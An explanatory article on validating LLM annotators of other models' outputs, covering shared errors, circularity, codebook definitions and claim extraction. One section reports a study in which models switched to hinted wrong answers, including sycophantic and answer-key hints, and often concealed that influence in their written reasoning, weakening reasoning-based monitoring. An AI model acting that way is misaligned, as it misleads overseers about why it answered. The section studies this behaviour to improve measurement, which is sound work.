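# Validating language-model annotation of language-model outputs when both make the same mistakes

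## What it means for an annotator to share the model's failures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from very large quantities of human writing to write text in reply to a prompt. The people who build, buy and regulate these models want to know how often a model fails, such as what share of its answers contain a false statement or what share of its summaries misstate the original document. People can read the outputs and mark the failures, but few projects can pay them to read tens of thousands, so many evaluators use a second language model instead. Research papers usually call this second model a judge, but "annotator" is more exact because its job is to attach labels. The model it examines is called the evaluated model.

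Using one language model to annotate another's outputs only works if the annotator can detect the evaluated model's failures. When both models make the same mistake, the annotator passes the faulty output, so the measured failure rate depends partly on which failures the annotator misses. Researchers call this problem circularity.

### From an answer to a rate

In a typical measurement, the evaluated model answers a set of questions. The annotator may then extract the separate claims in each answer or assign a label such as "false", "unsafe" or "unsupported", and often it does both in turn. An analyst counts the labels and divides by the number of answers or claims to get a rate.

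*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three LLMs to label individual claims from AI search as supported or unsupported. Two people each labelled about a hundred claims so the researchers could count the LLMs' errors. Against the first person's labels, Grok 4.1 Fast wrongly flagged 6 supported claims and passed 14 unsupported ones. Against the second person's, the counts were 3 and 7. Its labels also gave lower rates of unsupported claims in the main analysis, which the researchers attributed to its leniency as an annotator.

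Counting errors this way requires reference labels, which people or an external check assign without relying on the annotator. A positive is an output that contains the failure. A miss is a positive that the annotator does not flag, and a false alarm is an output without the failure that the annotator flags. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them contain a false claim, and the annotator labels them as follows.

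| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a false claim | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Contains no false claim | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of outputs that contain the failure: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the annotator flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
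- Specificity is the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real positives: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two labellers who assign labels independently, each at its own overall rate, then kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). In the table, the annotator and the reference labels agree on 935 of the 1,000 outputs, so p_o is 0.935. Chance agreement is 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.80, so kappa is 0.135 / 0.20, or about 0.68. The subtraction matters because failures are rare here. An annotator that never flagged anything would agree with the reference labels 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

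Without reference labels, the analyst has only the bottom row of the table: 125 flags, and hence a reported rate of 12.5%.

Papers differ on what they count as a positive. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 LLMs as annotators of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. A positive in that study is a correct output, so its true positive rate of above 96% is the specificity in the terms above. The annotators were much worse at catching incorrect feedback, so their sensitivity was low.

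### How circularity differs from ordinary error

An annotator with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes errors, but an analyst who has estimated those two figures can use them to correct the reported rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction assumes that the figures hold for the outputs being annotated.

The false claims in a model's outputs are the ones that model tends to make, not a random sample of all false claims, so an annotator with the same misconceptions will tend to accept them. The annotator is more likely to miss this model's errors than errors of the same kind from elsewhere, and most likely to miss those it would have made itself. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns more generally that estimates can become biased when an annotator performs unevenly across the evaluation set.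 With shared error, that unevenness depends on which mistakes the evaluated model makes.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 false claims in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs rest on one false belief, which the annotator shares. "False belief" here loosely means a falsehood that a model reliably repeats and accepts. The annotator catches 20% of those 60 claims and 90% of the other 40, so it catches 12 + 36 = 48 of the 100 false claims. Its specificity is still 95%.

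| | No shared belief | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 80 | 48 |
| False claims missed | 20 | 52 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Reported rate (true rate 10%) | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 48% |
| Precision | 64% | 52% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The annotator that misses half of the false claims gives a rate closer to the truth than the better annotator does, but only because its 45 false alarms happen to offset most of its 52 misses. An analyst would see nothing in the figure of 9.3% to suggest a problem. The 93 flagged outputs are also a poor guide for repairing the model, because only 12 of them come from the belief behind most of its errors.

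Both columns could describe the same annotator. If one false claim in seven in a test set rests on the shared belief, an annotator that catches 20% of those claims and 90% of all other false claims would have a sensitivity of exactly 80%. Its developer could correctly measure that 80% and then use the annotator on a model for which six in ten false claims rest on the belief. Correcting the 9.3% with the test-set figures would then give an estimate of 5.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected number.

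Shared errors distort comparisons between models as well. A second model might also make 100 false claims in 1,000 outputs, none of them resting on the shared belief. The annotator would flag 90 of those claims and 45 sound outputs, for a rate of 13.5%. The first model would appear more truthful by about four percentage points, although the two are equally unreliable.

### Four routes to shared error

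The most general cause of shared failures is common training data. Companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so a widespread falsehood there can turn up in models that have no other connection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions and found strongly correlated errors (0.74 to 0.82). It gives overlapping training data as one possible explanation, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture. Forecasting is an imperfect test of this explanation, though, because all good forecasters are wrong together when an unlikely event happens, whatever they learned from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using benchmark questions with fixed answers, and it also found that models often agreed when both were wrong.

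An annotator may also miss an error because it, like the model it is checking, does not know the answer, even if the two share no false belief. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared LLM annotators with human experts, separating questions the annotator could answer correctly itself from those it could not. In one set of comparisons, GPT-4o without a reference answer had a kappa of 0.78 with the experts on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the rest. Adding a correct reference answer to the prompt closed most of the gap, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main cause. The drop was less steep in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), where a model picked the better of two responses 87.7% of the time on queries where it could improve its own answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it needed a user's feedback to do so.

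When the same model, or two models of one family, both generates and annotates the outputs, the two roles share training data and gaps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, gives the example of a GPT-based annotator that scores GPT-written clinical text highly because models of that family systematically fail to recognise the errors in it. Teams can create this overlap by accident. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that it can arise when the system and its evaluation simply use the same underlying LLM or a similar prompt. Annotators may also favour the output of their own family, a known bias listed in *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This is a separate fault, since an annotator can favour a familiar style and still identify factual errors, but both faults make a related model look better than it is.

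Finally, shared failures can arise during development. If a team uses the annotator's output to build or tune a system, it removes the failures that the annotator flags and leaves the others. In the running example, a developer who repaired all 48 false claims that the annotator caught would still have the 52 it missed. If the annotator missed those again, its sensitivity on the repaired system would be zero.

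Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, demonstrated the effect with data from TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. They took the top 60 systems from a 2024 task and re-ordered each system's results by the grades of Umbrela, an LLM annotator that grades how relevant a document is to a query. They then scored the re-ordered results with Umbrela's grades and, separately, with human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under Umbrela's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human grades. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs before the re-ordering and 18% afterwards. The re-ordering did make the systems better by the human measure, so using an annotator to improve a system can be sensible, but that annotator is then no longer a sound measure of the result.

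The influence can be less direct. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied the evaluation of models trained on text written by another LLM. Annotators were biased towards these "student" models when the annotator and the LLM that wrote the training text were the same model, when one was derived from the other, or when both belonged to the same family.

### Why running the annotator again does not help

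Averaging several labels reduces random errors, which fall on different items each time, but not shared errors, which fall on the same items each time. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about people who label search results. If the workers systematically misunderstand what searchers want, collecting more labels from them cannot fix the problem.

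A majority vote can even make the results worse. Suppose the annotator labels every output five times, each run is an independent draw with the chances given above, and the majority decides. The majority will flag a false claim 99% of the time if each run has a 90% chance of flagging it, but only 6% of the time if each run has a 20% chance. The vote catches about 43 of the 100 false claims, where a single run caught 48. It also removes nearly all of the 45 false alarms that had offset missed claims in the count, so the reported rate drops from 9.3% to 4.4%. If the annotator instead gives each output the same label on every run, the vote changes nothing.

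Agreement between different annotators is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM annotators had an agreement score of 0.41 on one of the rating scales (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each LLM's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). The human annotators' own agreement score was 0.09, so their average was itself an unreliable standard.

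### Whether human labels break the circle

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that using one LLM to judge another "leads to circular effects that render the evaluation invalid". She argues that the scores don't distinguish text that sounds like an LLM's writing from text that meets the user's need. She attributes this to using the same approach to produce the work and to grade it, as when a fifth-grader grades their own essays, rather than to the quality of the LLM.

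Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that calibrating the annotator cannot remove the circularity, because one generated statement still serves as the justification for another. But their proof assumes a system that treats an LLM's output as an observation of the world. They acknowledge that it does not apply to a system that distinguishes the two. Testing an annotator against reference labels is one way to make that distinction.

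AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) tells software teams that they can usually use one model both to produce outputs and to judge them, since these are different tasks. It says the main test is how well the labels match human judgement. It recommends giving the annotator a narrow yes-or-no question, checking its sensitivity and specificity on held-out labelled examples, and trying another model if the match is poor. Thomas and colleagues had already worked this way at Microsoft. They collected a small set of careful labels from real searchers and chose the LLM and prompt that best reproduced them. The resulting labels matched the searchers' better than those of any group of human labellers in their study.

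The defence's logic seems right. People can discover a sensitivity of 48% by labelling outputs themselves, and an annotator with a known sensitivity has a known error. Dietz concedes much of this. She calls labels that people assign without seeing the machine's answer a safe way to avoid anchoring, the tendency to go along with an answer one has already seen. But she objects that people find complex outputs hard to grade and grade them inconsistently. The two sides therefore disagree less about circularity than about how good the human labels can be.

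The defence works only if the labelled examples are outputs of the current version of the evaluated model, because the mix of errors changes from one model to the next. An annotator that passed at 80% on the test set with one shared error in seven would give its users false confidence.

Whether validation reveals shared failures also depends on which figure the team checks. *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) reports kappa between the LLM and independent human labels to address its concern about circularity. This is sound practice, but a single kappa does not separate misses from false alarms. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on AI search, asks researchers to report sensitivity and specificity as well. Raw agreement is the least informative of these figures when failures are rare.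 In the running example, it falls only from 93.5% to 90.3% as missed false claims rise from 20 to 52.

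## Deciding what counts as a claim or a failure before labelling

Human labels can reveal what an annotator missed only if the people and the annotator use the same definition of what they are labelling. When two annotators disagree about an output, one may have misapplied a shared definition, or they may be using different definitions. A better annotator fixes only the first problem, because the second requires someone to decide which definition to use.

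In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give the example of the message "you are awful at this" in an online game. It might be toxic because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech if hate speech means an attack on a protected group.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four sets of written rules, or codebooks, that annotators use to identify protests in news reports. The codebook for ACLED, a dataset on conflict and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook has no minimum size and includes violent protests. Two careful annotators using these different codebooks could therefore give opposite labels to a report of angry youths smashing shop windows.

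Halterman and Keith argue that language models make it easy to skip defining a concept before labelling. Human annotators given a vague instruction ask questions, such as whether strikes count as protests, which force the analyst to write a rule. A model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels without asking anything. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found underspecified concepts in both prompts and human codebooks, but argues that they may be a greater threat with a model, because human annotators may share an understanding from their training or meetings.

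Later steps can't repair an incomplete definition. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that neither a more accurate model nor statistical correction with human labels removed the resulting bias. The people who supply those labels follow the same codebook, so the correction moves the estimate towards the wrong target. If a team wants to count misleading claims but its codebook covers only false ones, even a perfect correction gives the rate of false claims.

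### What the codebook has to settle

The unit of annotation has to be chosen first because it sets the denominator of the error rate. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 outputs contained a false claim, a rate of 10%. If every output makes five claims and each faulty output has just one false claim, then 2% of claims are false. A reader who compares one model's per-output rate with another's per-claim rate will be misled. A sentence-level codebook also needs a rule for sentences that combine a true claim with a false one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends declaring in advance whether the annotator judges items singly or against each other, whether it must support its label with quoted text, and whether it may use tools such as search. Requiring a quotation is especially useful here because it lets a reviewer see which claim the annotator judged.

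The codebook needs a separate rule for implied claims. "Sales fell after the new manager arrived" suggests that the manager caused the fall without stating it. If the codebook covers only stated claims, the sentence is accurate as long as the dates are right, but it may be a failure if the codebook also covers what a reader would infer. Either rule can work, but the second needs a limit, such as counting only inferences that most readers would draw from that sentence alone.

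Hedged claims cause a similar problem. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "may have opened in 1931" when it opened in 1932. An annotator who judges the sentence as worded will probably pass it, and one who ignores the hedge will flag it. A model that hedges constantly would look much more accurate to the first annotator. One solution is to label hedges separately and report the error rate under both readings.

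But a hedge doesn't necessarily make a text hard to label. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether hedging, negation, rare words and other general features predicted disagreement between annotators. Hedging had no statistically significant effect. The only feature that did was text length, for the human annotators. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a passage fits the rules of the particular task. If so, a team has to find its borderline cases by trying out the codebook.

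In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) tested two published codebooks with Llama 3.3 70B. In a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to any body found with marks of violence. The model labelled 30% of the cases whose reference label was "other" as assassinations. In a codebook for statements about European summits, one rule classed statements with "must" or "should" as neutral, while another let statements about future actions count as claiming credit, so a single statement could satisfy both.

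Tai and Li rewrote the faulty rules and tested them on new documents. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other". But a revision they developed with another model, Gemma, raised Gemma's score on one class by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029, so a team should test its wording on the annotator it will use.

Codebooks also leave out rules that their users have only discussed. Tai and Li note that the trained team behind the summit codebook reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders working from the published text reached about 0.43. (Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.) Like the independent coders, a model given only the published text doesn't have the unwritten rules.

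Researchers sometimes discover a gap in the codebook only after labelling. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the codebook left one boundary question unanswered, and one of the three human annotators consistently interpreted it differently from the other two. The researchers reported the affected items as not measurable, which lost some data but avoided choosing the definition after seeing the results.

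Finally, annotators need a "cannot tell" label, with stated conditions for using it. The Pakistan codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere, and the model made errors in both directions. "Cannot tell" would have the same weakness if it just meant "unsure". It helps to separate cases with missing evidence, which someone may be able to find, from cases the rules don't decide. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding all unclear cases as zero may raise agreement while making the measure less valid. When failures are being counted, this coding also lowers the reported failure rate.

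A model may not follow a codebook even when the codebook is complete. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a model may draw on the definition, its existing associations with the label's name, or labelled examples in the prompt. Ordinary performance scores can't show which it used when all of them lead to the same answer. Tai and Li used a simple test for the influence of label names, replacing the class names with codes such as "L001" and running the annotation again. In their two cases, the names did not seem to be causing the errors.

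### A failure rate that depended on the definition

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to monitor them by reading it. This works only if the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested how much the measured rate of non-disclosure depends on the classifier applied to the reasoning. The companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), describes the experiment that produced the data.

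Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Four types of hint presented this answer as a Stanford professor's belief ("sycophancy"), the model's own earlier choice ("consistency"), the automated grader's expected answer ("grader"), or the result of unauthorised access to the answer key ("unethical"). A fifth type ("metadata") put the answer inside tags that looked like part of the dataset. Young kept the cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. The classifier comparison covers 10,276 of these cases and excludes a sixth hint type, which only reordered the options.

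Young ran three classifiers on every case. The first searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to the professor. The second, a pipeline, used the same patterns and sent any reasoning without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

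Young reports how often each classifier found an acknowledgement. This report counts a missing acknowledgement, the failure, as the positive, so each rate below is 100% minus his. The failure rate was 25.6% with the patterns alone, 17.4% with the pipeline and 30.3% with Sonnet. The first figure is doubtful because Young's results by hint type imply about 18% for the patterns. The other two match his published counts.

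| Hint | Cases | Failure rate, pipeline | Failure rate, Sonnet | Difference (points) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 2.7% | 46.1% | +43.4 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 31.4% | 64.5% | +33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 39.6% | 30.1% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 11.6% | 20.6% | +9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 19.4% | 22.3% | +2.9 | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 17.4% | 30.3% | +12.9 | 0.28 |

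For sycophancy hints, Sonnet flagged 883 cases that the pipeline passed, while the pipeline flagged only two that Sonnet passed. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. Young attributes the gap to two definitions of acknowledgement, one requiring only that the model mention the hint and the other that its argument depend on the hint. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline passes the case because its patterns match the mention of the professor, but Sonnet flags it because it treats the professor as incidental to the stated argument.

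The companion paper complicates this explanation. According to Young, the panel and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the answer depended on the hint. The difference in definition therefore comes from the pattern search, which passes any case that mentions the hint before a language model sees it. That difference can't explain the 722 cases, 297 of them with metadata hints, that the pipeline flagged and Sonnet passed, because there the panel and Sonnet disagreed despite having the same prompt. Some of the metadata cases involve implied references. For example, Sonnet accepted a remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the hidden answer key. The panel also read reasoning cut to 4,000 characters, so it may have missed some acknowledgements.

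The choice of classifier also affected which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest failure rate of the 12 models under the pipeline (1.1%) but the seventh lowest under Sonnet (31.7%). OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The companion paper describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts or with the rank correlation of 0.67.

Young checked whether the classifiers agreed with each other but did not check any of them against human labels, so the study can't establish which rate is closest to the truth under either definition. It does show that a rate means little without the labelling rule used to produce it. Counting mentions is better for a team that wants to know whether a reader would learn of the hint at all. The stricter rule is better for judging whether the model gave its real reason, since in all these cases the model had switched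 to the hinted answer.

### Separating ambiguity from error

A disagreement with a reference label could come from the annotator, the label or the codebook. Tai and Li sort disagreements by reading five to ten documents for each common type of error. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the annotator is wrong. If it clearly supports the annotator, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the reference labels are at fault. If the codebook is incomplete or contradictory, they rewrite it. If only a new substantive rule could settle the case, someone who knows the subject has to decide. In the Pakistan data, near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so Tai and Li did not change that part of the codebook.

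Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate the split statistically for labels on an ordered scale, such as a rating from 1 to 4. They call an error of one step "boundary ambiguity" and an error of two or more steps "conceptual misidentification". Two people who did not help make the reference labels then annotate a small sample with the model's instructions. Let h be the human error rate for one type of error and m the model's. The part of the model's error that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task is

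task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

and the rest is specific to the model. If people make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 percentage points and the model for 22.5.

Xu and colleagues tried this on four educational tasks, such as rating the grammar of language learners' sentences. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in the model-specific part of the error. The task-driven part changed by less than one point on each task. They conclude that better models and prompts do little about ambiguity in the task.

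That may be true, but the formula makes the result likely. If the model's error in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the task-driven part falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, because the human rate has not changed. The formula compares overall rates without checking whether the people and the model erred on the same items. The main results rest on 20 items per task, and the method assumes every item has a true label. The method takes little effort and gives a first indication of whether a task is hard for people too, but reading the disputed cases gives firmer evidence.

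Nakamura and colleagues do not assume that each text has one true label. They had 13 language models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies using the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. Many apparent model errors were therefore on texts where the human coders also disagreed. In one study, a revised codebook with clearer rules raised the coders' agreement score from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the three researchers themselves, working without joint training, so a practised team might have agreed more from the start.

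One proposal for handling the remaining ambiguity is to report a range. Reviewers mark an item as ambiguous if they can't rule out a second defensible label. Ambiguous items all count as negatives in the lower bound and as positives in the upper bound.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs from each of two models.

| | Clear failures | Ambiguous | Clear non-failures | Range of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
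| Model A | 80 | 40 | 880 | 8.0% to 12.0% |
| Model B | 95 | 10 | 895 | 9.5% to 10.5% |

Model A looks better if the team counts ambiguous outputs as sound, and worse if it counts them as failures. The team therefore can't tell from the data which model fails less often, although either rule alone would have produced a ranking that looked clear.

Reviewers can't read every item in larger collections. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models to guess which items are ambiguous, then adjust that guess using a random sample that people have reviewed. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 6% of 10,000 outputs as ambiguous. If it marks 30 in a random sample of 500 but reviewers find 40, the estimated share of ambiguous outputs rises by two points to 8%, and the range is eight points wide. The random sample is essential because models that apply the rules the same way will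 agree on some ambiguous items, and leaving those out makes the range too narrow.

They applied the method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, asking which countries present climate change as a security threat. Even with a codebook written for the task, the reviewers judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. The estimated link between a country's position and its use of security language could change sign depending on which defensible labels were used. Methods that forced one label on each passage gave much more precise estimates, but only by ignoring this ambiguity.

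The simple form of the range assumes that the labels on clear items are correct. An annotator's misses on those items need separate bounds.

### Why the annotator's confidence does not help

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested whether an annotator with the wrong definition reports low confidence. They used nine language models and five datasets of toxic or hateful posts. They gave the models either the dataset's own definition or one from a related task, and asked for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

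Narrow substitute definitions lowered the share of posts the models flagged by as much as 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by up to 13. The models' confidence hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 82.0% with the correct definition to 76.4% with the worst substitute, while mean confidence went from 88.1% to 88.5%.

These were mostly models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But the confidence score only concerns whether a post meets the definition in the prompt, and a model can be rightly certain of that even when the definition is wrong for the team's purpose.

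Improving the prompts with definitions, examples and automatic tuning corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the task's name. Casanova and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words and comparing its answer with the codebook before annotation starts. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, though the correlation was moderate (0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). They also recommend running the annotator with several plausible definitions and reporting how much the results change.

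## Extracting claims: what is invented, misplaced or left out

Once a team has decided what counts as a claim, a language model usually lists the claims in each output. The model may add a claim that the output doesn't contain, attach a real statement to the wrong subject, or leave a claim out. The fact check then covers only the listed claims, so these errors affect the reported rate.

### One answer in five steps

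Suppose someone asks why the Wexby ferry closed, and the evaluated model replies:

> The Wexby ferry was a much-loved service that carried 900 passengers a day. The council bought it from the Reed family in 1962, after it had lost money for ten years. It closed in 1971 because the new bridge took its traffic.

In this hypothetical example, the ferry actually carried 300 passengers a day and closed because its boat failed a safety inspection. The rest is accurate, and the bridge did take some of the ferry's traffic. A good extraction gives five claims: the passenger number, the purchase, the losses, the closing date and the reason for closing. The first and last are false, so the failure rate is 40%.

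The annotator first selects the sentences that assert something checkable. The opening sentence mixes an opinion ("much-loved") with a number. If the annotator discards the whole sentence as opinion, nobody checks the figure of 900 passengers, which is a miss. If it lists "the ferry was much-loved" as a claim, the fact check will probably find no evidence and flag it, which is a false alarm.

Next, the annotator resolves ambiguous words. In "It had lost money", "it" could refer to the ferry or the council. If the model meant the ferry, an annotator that chooses the council will probably flag a claim the model never made. The wrong reading can also hide an error if it is true and the intended reading is false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extraction system, Claimify, that drops a sentence if readers would be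 unlikely to agree on its meaning. This avoids guessing, but Claimify also drops any clear claims in the same sentence, so the annotator misses any that are false.

The third step is to split sentences into single claims. An annotator might divide the last sentence into "the ferry closed in 1971" and "the new bridge took the ferry's traffic". Both are true, but the error was in the word "because", which the split removed, so the annotator misses it. Leaving the sentence whole is risky too. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Splitting also changes the denominator of the failure rate, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Dividing the purchase into three claims (the buyer, the seller and the year) would lower the rate from 40%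 to 29% with no change in the answer.

Each claim then needs enough context to make sense alone. "The council bought the ferry in 1962" does not name the town, so a search may return evidence about a different ferry and lead to the wrong verdict. But an annotator can also add too much. If it writes "the steam ferry" when the boat ran on diesel, the annotator's mistake is counted against the evaluated model. If it replaces the answer's figure of 900 passengers with the correct figure, 300, it removes an error that the evaluation was supposed to find.

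Finally, the annotator attaches the passage that each claim came from. Models often tidy up quotations, for example by writing "The council bought the ferry" where the answer has "The council bought it". A program that requires an exact match will reject this quotation and perhaps the claim with it. If the rejected claim is false, the result is a miss. An annotator may also attach a genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim, which can produce a false alarm.

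This last step is still difficult for current systems. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, the best system scored 84.9% (F1) at finding the page that held a value but only 46.4% at finding the exact words. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) counted a passage as verifiable if a model given only that passage would reach the same answer. About half of the passages that models cited for their own answers failed this test.

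*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which deals with data on plants and animals, had a better result. Its author read 100 quotations that a program had already found in the source and judged that all of them supported the extracted values, so the true rate of support is probably above 96%. But the system's own author was the only judge, and the sample left out four categories that were audited separately.

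One model often performs every step of claim extraction. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used a small model, Llama 3 8B, to split 170 answers into claims, resolve references, restore missing relations, add context and revise the result. When the same model does all of this, a misreading at an early step is likely to go uncorrected in the later ones.

### Why omissions are harder to find

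A reviewer can check an invented claim against the answer because it is on the list of extracted claims. To find a missing claim, the reviewer has to reread the answer and notice that something in it is not on the list. People who label only the extracted claims will miss it, however careful they are.

Language models are poor at finding what a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested annotators on clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They either removed a known fact from an accurate note or added or altered one, then measured how reliably an annotator scored the flawed note below the intact one. On this measure, where guessing scores 0.5, eight annotator designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

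Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the model's detection of omissions good enough to use. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2%. They also cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so difficulty with omissions may be particular to language models.

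*OmitEHR* (2026) compared an LLM annotator with a detector built to find omissions. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from each, all from the same 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 83 of the annotator's and 141 of the detector's. Both confirmed only 17 and 71, respectively, so they often disagreed about which omissions mattered.

The same approach works for claim extraction, where it means listing everything the answer asserts and then looking for each item among the extracted claims. But writing that list is also an extraction. If the same model writes both lists, it may leave the same claim out of each, and the comparison will not show the omission.

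A person can write the list instead. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, did this for 720 tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. One of the researchers listed the claims in each batch of 30 tweets, and they matched this list to the claims Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted. When they checked the model's claims against the tweets, 88% were correct for the election and 87% for the World Cup. But the model found only 56% of the claims on the human list for the election and 63% for the World Cup, counting partial matches. Counting only exact matches, it found 29% and 23%. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which asked for the main claims in each batch, while the researcher went through the tweets one by one.

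*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a much better result from a different kind of check. Two of its authors reviewed 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and found only three missing claims. The answers were probably easier to extract claims from than opinionated tweets. But the reviewers started from the extracted claims, and people may overlook omissions after reading a list that looks complete. It is stronger evidence if reviewers list the claims themselves before seeing the model's list, and the sample needs to include outputs in which the model found no claims.

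### How Claimify scores an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft Research, also proposed a way to score any extraction method. It has three criteria.

The source text entails an extracted claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. GPT-4o labelled each claim as entailed or not, based on the claim's source sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question.

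Coverage means that the claims capture everything checkable in the text and nothing else. The researchers measured it for whole sentences and for smaller pieces of information. For the sentence score, three people set the standard by labelling 6,490 sentences from 396 chatbot answers according to whether each contained a checkable claim. For the finer score, GPT-4o split each sentence into pieces, marked each as checkable or not, and judged whether the extracted claims covered it.

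The third criterion, decontextualization, is whether a claim carries the context it needs. People find it hard to judge consistently how much context is enough, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context would change the verdict. GPT-4o rewrites a claim C as C_max, which includes all the available context. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately and checks whether the evidence supports that version.

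In the ferry example, C might be "the council bought the ferry in 1962" and C_max "the Wexby council bought the Wexby ferry from the Reed family in 1962". There are three bad outcomes:

- The evidence for C supports it, but neither search supports C_max. The short claim may have hidden an error, which would be a miss.
- The evidence supports C_max but not C. The short claim would cause a false alarm.
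- Both versions pass, but the evidence for C doesn't support C_max, perhaps because it concerns another town's ferry. The verdict is right for the wrong reason.

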